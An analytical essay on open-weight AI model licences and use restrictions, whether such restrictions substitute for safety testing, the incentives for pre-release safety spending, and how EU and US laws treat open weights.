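Refusal training changes a model's answers, while a licence can restrict what people do with them. An engineer at a power company and a student might ask for the same forecasting code, and neither request is a good reason for refusal. But Meta forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. In an example from Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an electric company that runs the grid for the city of Burlington may not use Llama to manage it, although doing so could be legal.

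A licence also continues to apply after someone retrains a model, which may remove its refusals. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the models before Gemma 4, extend to modified copies and to other models trained to imitate Gemma. They incorporate the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which bans attempts to circumvent safety filters. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) similarly bans removing safety measures.

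In principle, a licence could help with faulty copies that a developer can't recall. The first Gemma terms required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, according to Willison (2024). He disliked the clause because an update can break carefully tested prompts. The current terms don't include the clause.

A licence prevents misuse only if the user obeys it or the developer discovers a breach and acts. A model's refusal takes effect immediately, even when the user is anonymous and nobody at the company will see the request. In the Gemma terms, Google reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no known way to switch off a copy on someone else's machine.

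### Harmful uses and commercial rivals

Some licence terms are meant to protect the public from harmful uses, while others protect the developer from competitors. Readers can easily mistake strict commercial terms for safety measures.

| Model | Licence | Limits on harmful use | Limits on commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | Gemma Terms of Use | Long list | None based on company size |
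| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Llama 4 | Llama 4 Community License | Long list, including military use and critical infrastructure | Largest companies need Meta's permission |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | A usage policy, contents not known | None in the licence |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | Military use and critical infrastructure, at least | Larger hosting companies need a separate agreement |
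| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Users must obey the law | None |
| Phi | MIT | None | None |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source software licences. They let anyone use, change and sell the work for any purpose, as long as they meet a few conditions, such as keeping the copyright notices.

The lists of banned uses for Gemma and Llama 4 overlap a good deal. Both include malware, harassment, fraud and the unlicensed practice of medicine or law. Google also lists automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. Meta requires developers to tell their users about any known dangers of a system built on Llama 4.

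OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss is two sentences long. In the first, OpenAI says it wants people to use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically. The second requires users to comply with the law, which they already had to do. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Muse Glimmer has an Apache 2.0 licence, and the hosting company Baseten also mentions a usage policy for the model.

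The commercial limits have little to do with danger. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires a company to seek permission if it had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model came out. The clause doesn't affect companies that pass that number later, so it applies only to a few firms that were already huge. Llama 2 had the same limit, which Fortune (2023) said was at odds with the altruistic tone of Meta's announcement. Meta also barred people from using Llama 2 and Llama 3 to train other models, but has allowed this since Llama 3.1 if they credit Llama.

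The limit for Muse Spark Open is also commercial. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Meta could use these agreements to demand abuse monitoring, but it is not known whether it does. As reported, the rule lets a small host offer the model without an agreement even if it does no monitoring, and requires a large host to negotiate even if it has a good abuse team.

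Mistral also uses more than one licence. According to IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), it released its Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0, but other models have a non-production licence, under which nobody may supply them commercially without a further grant from Mistral. xAI's community licence for Grok 2.5 restricts using the model to train competing ones.

A model's licence can restrict commercial use without prohibiting harmful uses. Stanford CRFM (2024), a university research centre, reproduced a list of models without acceptable-use policies. One of them had a licence that forbade commercial use. Some of the models' developers had put a warning in the model card instead. One advised against using its model with the public unless the deployer added guardrails and got users' consent.

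### Whether bans replace safety work

The substitution claim is that a developer bans a harmful use instead of testing for it or adding safeguards, because a ban costs little and shifts the blame to the user.

Bans are cheap to write, and licences and use policies do shift responsibility to users. The Gemma terms make users solely responsible for what the model produces. Meta goes further with Llama 4, requiring users to indemnify the company against other people's claims arising from their use of the model. But Apache 2.0 and MIT also disclaim liability, so a developer doesn't need a list of forbidden uses to do that. A list may still help a company's public image, because if someone misuses the model, the company can point out that it had banned that use.

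It is much less clear that developers write bans *in place of* safety work. If they do, models with strict licences should have received less safety work than comparable models with permissive ones.

OpenAI's gpt-oss fits this prediction. Among open models from the four main developers, it has one of the most permissive licences and the most thorough worst-case testing, which OpenAI calls an additional layer of evaluation. The licence places almost no contractual limits on users, so the company relied on evidence about the model.

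Google and Meta did more safety work on the models with stricter terms, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they used those terms as a substitute. Google published its widest set of tests for dangerous capabilities for Gemma 2, which came with a long list of forbidden uses. It published none for Gemma 4, which has no such list. Meta gave extra safety training to Muse Spark Open, which has a stricter licence than Muse Glimmer, and inferred two of Muse Glimmer's three risk ratings from another model.

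Strict licence terms don't necessarily lead to more safety work. Muse Spark Open needed more safety work than Muse Glimmer because it is far more capable. It is also worth more to a rival host, which could explain its stricter licence. Phi is also hard to square with the claim that licences substitute for safety work. Microsoft put it through several rounds of red-teaming and retraining and released it under a licence with no use restrictions, but has published no weapons tests for it. Grok 2.5 may fit the claim better, since it has a restrictive licence and no known new tests before release, but xAI may have run tests without reporting them.

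The best evidence on whether use bans substitute for safety tests would come from a developer that dropped its bans and changed nothing else. Google came closest when it moved from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. If its bans had been substituting for tests, it should have needed more tests without them, but it published fewer. Two other possible explanations, neither flattering to Google, are that it had never relied much on the bans or that it was cutting back on anything that slowed a release.

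Google bans the use of Gemma 3 to make malware but has published no hacking tests for the model, so the ban is one of the few visible measures against this danger. There is no evidence that the ban influenced Google's decision to test less, but someone reading the policy could easily think Google had dealt with the problem.

### Detecting and punishing a breach

A developer can't enforce a ban unless it learns of a breach. Meta says it has no access to the inputs or outputs of Llama models that other people run, unless those people publish them or send them to Meta. It depends on employees, customers, researchers and victims to notice misuse and report it to an email address it provides.

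A ban deters someone when the expected penalty is greater than the gain:

*p* × *L* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance that the developer finds out and acts, *L* is what the user would then lose, and *g* is the gain from the forbidden use. In an invented example, a company could gain $200,000 from a forbidden use but would lose $10 million in contracts and legal costs if caught. The ban deters it if *p* is above 2%, which is plausible for a company with many employees and a public product. For someone running a model alone at home, *p* is close to zero. A criminal already risks prison, so a claim for breach of contract adds very little deterrence.

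Bans therefore work best on lawful uses by companies with something to lose, such as the grid operator in Meta's example. They are least likely to stop people who want to build a weapon, even though those people could do the most harm with a model whose release can't be undone.

Developers also depend on other people to pass the terms on. Under the old Gemma terms, anyone who shares the model must include the use restrictions as an enforceable part of their own agreement. If Google terminates someone's licence for a breach, that person must delete every copy, but Google would usually be unable to check that they had.

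A few cases show people both keeping and removing the terms. Unsloth's compressed version of Muse Spark Open still carries the Muse licence label, and a project on Hugging Face displays the notice Google requires for Gemma. But Kenan023214 removed OpenAI's policy from a repository for gpt-oss-20b in *Delete USAGE_POLICY*. Anyone who downloads the model from there may never learn that the policy exists.

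The deletion also points to a weakness in OpenAI's arrangement. OpenAI says that use under Apache 2.0 is "subject to" its usage policy, but Apache doesn't require people who redistribute the model to pass on a separate policy. Someone who received the model with only the Apache licence could argue that they never agreed to the usage policy. This matters little for gpt-oss, because the policy requires so little, but it would be a real problem for a developer that put a serious list of bans in a separate file.

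These cases can't show how common either behaviour is. A study could sample a few thousand models derived from Gemma 3 or Llama 4 and count how many still carry the original terms, although that wouldn't show whether users follow those terms. It is also unclear how often developers have sued over forbidden uses or had models taken down. Some enforcement may never become public, because a company that gets a letter from Meta's lawyers will often stop the forbidden use.

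### The case for use restrictions

Licences do influence organisations that have lawyers. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the licences and use policies for models on the company's platform, including Llama, and makes customers responsible for following them. *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, from the Korean company SK Telecom, explains that Llama 2 may not be used for illegal or harmful purposes and that derived models must carry the same restrictions. A manager who reads this guide before starting a project may drop a prohibited use without Meta's involvement.

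Use restrictions also give a hosting company grounds to act against customers who misuse a model. The old Gemma terms count a hosted service as distribution, so a host has to put the restrictions in its own customer agreement. If a customer uses the model for phishing, the host can close the account without arguing about whether the customer broke a law. This is probably the strongest argument for the restrictions, since many people use open models through hosts.

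The bans on removing safeguards are more doubtful. Read literally, they also cover researchers who remove a model's refusals in order to test how dangerous it is, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. An attacker will ignore the ban, but a university's lawyers might tell its researchers to follow it. Meta lets researchers and others ask for permission and decides case by case, which helps, though it gives the company some say over who tests its models.

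### Google's move to Apache 2.0

Google gave three reasons for releasing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, none of which concerns safety. It wanted developers to have the autonomy to build on the models as they see fit, control over where they run them, and clear rights without "prescriptive terms of service". In its launch post, Google said it was responding to feedback.

Developers had good reason to want the change. Ornith-1.0, a coding model that the company DeepReinforce built on Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, has an MIT licence. Willison (2026) notes that this appears compatible with both underlying models' licences, and calls the old Gemma terms "janky". If DeepReinforce had used Gemma 3, it would have had to pass Google's restrictions on to every user. Competition probably contributed to the change too, since Qwen 3.5 was also under Apache 2.0.

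When Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, it gave up its list of forbidden uses, the requirement that redistributors pass that list on, and the right to end a user's licence over a harmful use. It can't easily get these back for Gemma 4, because the copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable. If a company built a legal but harmful product on Gemma 4, Google could criticise the company publicly but couldn't order it to delete the model, whereas with Gemma 3 it could have tried.

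The loss is probably small for the most serious dangers, because a ban would hardly deter anyone planning an attack. It is larger for everyday harms by identifiable companies, such as careless automated decisions about who gets a job or a flat. Safety research also benefits somewhat, since anyone can now retrain Gemma 4 to look for dangerous abilities without breaching Google's terms.

Google still restricts how people use Gemma 4 on its own servers. According to a reply to Dawid_M in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, people who use the model through Google's interface must follow its Prohibited Use Policy, but those who download the weights don't have to. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations in its products.

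## Whether irreversible release attracts more or less safety spending

Writing a licence is cheap, but testing and retraining a model take money and time. Whether a developer does more testing and retraining on an open model than on a closed one depends partly on what the developer gains by finding a flaw before release.

### The argument for more spending

The argument has four steps:

1. Some serious flaws will survive ordinary testing.
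2. A developer can patch a closed model once it learns of a flaw, but it can't patch downloaded copies of an open one.
3. The same flaw will therefore do more harm over its lifetime in an open model, so finding it before release is worth more.
4. Developers spend more where finding a flaw is worth more.

The first three steps are fairly secure. The fourth is much weaker, because finding a flaw mostly benefits the people it would have harmed rather than the company that pays for the tests.

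Developers give irreversibility as a reason for caution. OpenAI cited it when it delayed gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines calls robust testing a necessary part of releasing a model. Thinking Machines also praises safe open-weight models as "public goods", but economists use that term for things people can benefit from without paying, and companies tend to underinvest in those.

### The argument for less spending

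The opposing argument is that open models attract less safety spending because their flaws hurt the developer less. Open models earn little, so a flaw in one loses few sales, and any harm it causes is hard to trace because the developer has no logs and someone else may have retrained the model. If a closed flagship proves unsafe, paying customers can leave. A developer with a limited number of specialists will therefore assign them to the flagship.

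Not all open models earn little. Mistral sells access to its open Large 4, and Meta requires large hosting companies to negotiate agreements for Muse Spark Open. The argument about tracing harm is more convincing, especially for copies that people run privately.

Customers care about some dangers much more than others. A business may cancel its contract if an assistant leaks client records, but it is unlikely to notice that the same model would help a stranger with a pathogen. Some customers dislike safeguards. Hugging Face's staff switched to an open model when closed models refused to help them respond to an intrusion.

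No developer is known to have said that it tests open models less because they earn less. Google probably came closest when it spoke of balancing development speed with targeted testing of Gemma 4.

### A model of one flaw

A small calculation can combine the two arguments. Let *p* be the chance that a serious flaw survives ordinary testing, and *L* the total harm it would do if never fixed. In a closed model, a share *f* of that harm occurs before the developer patches the flaw. The developer bears a share *s* of any harm, for example through lawsuits, and loses revenue *R* if the flaw appears in its paid service.

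The table gives the value of fixing the flaw before release, using illustrative numbers: *L* = 100, *f* = 0.1, *s* = 0.05 and *R* = 10.

| | Value to society | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | *pL* = 100*p* | *psL* = 5*p* |
| Closed model | *pfL* = 10*p* | *p*(*sfL* + *R*) = 10.5*p* |

Society gains ten times as much from fixing the open model, while the developer gains about twice as much from fixing the closed one. (Lost revenue doesn't count for society here because the customers usually go to a competitor.)

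If *p* is 0.2, fixing the open model is worth 20 to society but only 1 to the developer. Fixing the closed model is worth 2 to society and 2.1 to the developer. If each fix costs 1.5, a developer that considers only its own gains will fix the closed model and publish the open one with the flaw.

### What reverses the ordering

The developer gains more from fixing the open model when

*s*(1 − *f*)*L* > *R*

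The left side is the developer's share of the harm that a patch would have prevented. In the example it is 4.5, well below the 10 in lost revenue. Each row below changes only one number.

| Change | Developer's value, open | Developer's value, closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5*p* | 10.5*p* |
| Developer bears 15% of harm | 15*p* | 11.5*p* |
| Lifetime harm is 300 | 15*p* | 11.5*p* |
| Closed model loses only 2 in revenue | 5*p* | 2.5*p* |
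| Open model also loses 8 in revenue | 13*p* | 10.5*p* |
| Developer patches the closed model instantly | 5*p* | 10*p* |

With the other numbers fixed, the ordering reverses once *s* exceeds about 11%, *L* exceeds about 222 or *R* falls below 4.5. Faster patching alone can't reverse it, since the closed model stays ahead even with an instant patch.

Greater harm has less effect on safety spending than the table suggests, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. In a large enough disaster, the share of the damage it pays for falls as the harm grows. This matters most for biological weapons, where the case for careful testing before release is otherwise strongest.

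Whether irreversible release attracts more safety spending may depend on the type of flaw. Everyday faults such as leaked data or insulting answers drive customers away, so developers have more reason to fix them in closed models. Weapons-related flaws may lose few sales unless they cause a scandal, so developers might do more worst-case testing on their open models and more of their other safety work on their closed flagships. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss fits this pattern, but one case is weak evidence.

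Society's priority between the two models can also reverse. In the example, both models have the same lifetime harm, but a flagship is usually more capable. If a flaw in the flagship would do more than ten times as much harm as one in the other model, society gains more from fixing the flagship, even though the developer can patch it later.

The calculation also assumes that both fixes cost the same. A fix for an open model has to keep working after retraining, which makes it more expensive and sometimes impossible with current methods.

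### How law changes the developer's share

A law can raise *s* by making developers pay for harm or by making harm easier to trace to them. It can also fine developers for skipping required work, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such a fine adds to the value of doing the work without changing *s*.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | In force | Less documentation, if the licence qualifies |
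| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | No exemption |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary | Same duties, but safeguards must suit the type of release |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No exemption; publishing weights counts as deployment |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No exemption; publishing weights counts as deployment |
| Federal bills | Not passed | One expressly covers open release; unclear for others |

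#### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, developers of qualifying open models don't have to keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data (European Commission, *Article 53*).

The exemption requires an open licence. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) rules out licences that restrict use above a certain scale or require separate commercial terms, but allows proportionate restrictions for public safety. Gemma 4's Apache licence should qualify. Muse Spark Open's licence probably doesn't, because hosting companies above a revenue limit need a separate agreement. Kitson, however, describes the release as consistent with the exemption.

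The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. By the same rough estimate as for Phi-4, Muse Spark Open would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations if it were trained on about 40 trillion tokens. Microsoft used 33.55 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1, so Muse Spark Open could plausibly be on either side of the threshold.

People who retrain a model rarely take over the developer's duties. Under the guidelines, they normally become responsible as a provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes far less. The European Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above that threshold will change systemic risk, which suggests that the developer should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones. If regulators read the rule this way, *s* rises for open models.

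*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. Developers must take the release strategy into account, and their testers must match the skill of likely attackers. These duties apply to all models with systemic risk, but they demand more for an open model because its safeguards have to work without the developer's servers.

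The Code also limits how far a developer can reuse an earlier assessment. A developer can do less testing and skip outside evaluators if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must have no known difference in safeguards or other characteristics that materially increases the risk. An open version of a closed model would seem to fail this test if the closed model had relied on server filters.

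Publishing weights saves developers some work under the Code. The duty to protect a model from theft ends once its weights are published, and a closed model that is less capable than at least one open model is exempt from that duty. Publication can also satisfy the duty to give independent evaluators access after release.

Kitson reports that Meta refused to sign the Code, but it still has to comply with the Act in some other way. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, or $3 billion for one with a turnover of $100 billion. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Sorbonne Center for Artificial Intelligence's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The threat of a fine could make pre-release testing worthwhile even for a developer that expects no lawsuits.

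#### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that publishes the weights of a covered model must therefore publish a transparency report, which can be a model card, before or at the same time as the weights. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

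SB 53 also limits developers' use of the marginal-risk argument. They may disregard the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, but they can't dismiss a danger because someone else's open model already gives the same help.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Mistral Large 4 used about a sixth of that by the estimate given earlier, and Muse Spark Open would need roughly 400 trillion tokens in its main training run to reach it. Reinforcement learning also counts, but to reach the threshold it would have to use far more computing than the main run usually does. The laws treat open and closed models the same, but in practice they probably put more pressure on closed flagships.

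The original version of New York's frontier AI law covered models distilled from frontier models, whatever their own training compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That rule could have applied to Muse Glimmer if its teacher, Muse Spark, was above the threshold. Lawmakers removed the rule, along with a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have been especially demanding for open releases.

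Neither law does much to raise *s* directly. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A million dollars is only twice the prize fund of OpenAI's gpt-oss contest. The penalties mainly apply to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own safety framework. A promise to retrain an open model before release is therefore enforceable if the law covers the model, but a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less.

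The amended bill published by the New York State Senate gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights unchanged. It also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. This defence will be easier to use for an open model, because someone else will usually have run the model and may have altered it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version, she said that incident reports on models that unaffiliated third parties had modified could describe the limits of what the developer knew, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

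Companies that only host someone else's model have no duties as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a weakness for open models, because a host may be the only company able to see misuse as it happens.

California came closer to raising *s* with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have made developers liable when their models caused or materially enabled critical harms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, which they cannot do with downloaded copies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

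#### Federal bills

Congress has passed none of the federal proposals. A 2025 bill would prohibit developers from deploying a covered model unless they complied with a federal evaluation programme, and it explicitly counts open-source release as deployment. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over weights, code and training data on request. Evaluation before release would matter more for an open model, because the government can still order changes to a closed one later.

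The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It came from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* adds that the draft would stop states from enforcing laws on model development for three years. Senator Mark Warner's bill would establish testing before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. It is unclear whether any of these three proposals treats open weights differently from closed ones.

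### Reputation, rivalry and recruitment

A developer may care about its reputation even when no court or regulator is involved. Anyone can download an open model, break its refusals and publish the method, and others can repeat the demonstration for years. If the bad publicity also reduces sales of the developer's closed products, the developer has more reason to fix the open model. In the illustrative model, the two fixes are equally valuable to the developer when a flaw in the open model costs it 5.5 in other sales. But people may blame whoever retrained the model rather than the developer.

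Competition with Chinese open models probably reduces safety spending. A flaw in a developer's model adds less harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, and each week of testing gives a rival more time to win users. Competition could instead increase spending if governments and businesses preferred American models because they trusted them more.

Meta's plans show how a company can commit itself to a release under this pressure. On 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of American open-source AI, urging Washington to remove hurdles that make it harder to compete. Meta also announced plans to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta published the weights 66 days later. A public promise makes it awkward to cancel a release if the tests go badly, although here the long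 notice also gave testers more time. Nolan suggests that Meta hoped its commitment to openness would help it win users and government support, which are reasons to publish a model whether or not it has had extra safety work.

There is little public evidence on recruitment. Researchers who want others to see and use their work may prefer a company that publishes models, but this too gives the company a reason to publish models rather than to test them. Staff who worry about safety could have the opposite effect, since their case for delay is stronger when a release can't be undone.

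### Holding back as an alternative to spending

A developer that finds an open release too risky can keep the model closed instead of paying to make the release safe. Meta did this with Muse Wonder, though safety may have been only part of its reason.

To see when holding back is more attractive, suppose publishing a model is worth 3 to the developer, and again let *p* be 0.2 and *L* be 100. The developer's expected loss from an unfixed flaw is then 20*s*.

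| Developer's share of harm | Fix costs 1.5 | Fix costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Publish with the flaw | Publish with the flaw |
| 10% | Fix, then publish | Publish with the flaw |
| 20% | Fix, then publish | Hold back |

When the fix is cheap, making the developer pay for more of the harm leads it to make the fix. When the fix costs more than publication is worth, the developer publishes the flawed model if it pays for up to 15% of the harm, and keeps the model closed if it pays for more. A strict liability law could therefore lead to fewer open models rather than safer ones.

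Fewer releases may still be the better outcome. In the example, holding back avoids an expected harm of 20. But the public also loses the open model's benefits, such as independent research and tools for defenders. The developer has little reason to count those benefits unless they improve its reputation or bring in business.

Withholding models also affects which ones outsiders can compare. If developers publish the models that need little safety work and keep the others closed, even a careful company will appear to spend little on safety for open models. Spending records won't include what it would have cost to make a dangerous model safe to publish, because the company chose not to spend that money.

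A developer can also hold a model back temporarily. The Code of Practice lists initially withholding the weights as a possible safeguard, and Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the world changes, for example because software companies might patch the flaws it could exploit. Waiting reduces the benefit of publishing, since newer models will have overtaken the developer's own, but others then do and pay for much of the work that makes the eventual release safer.
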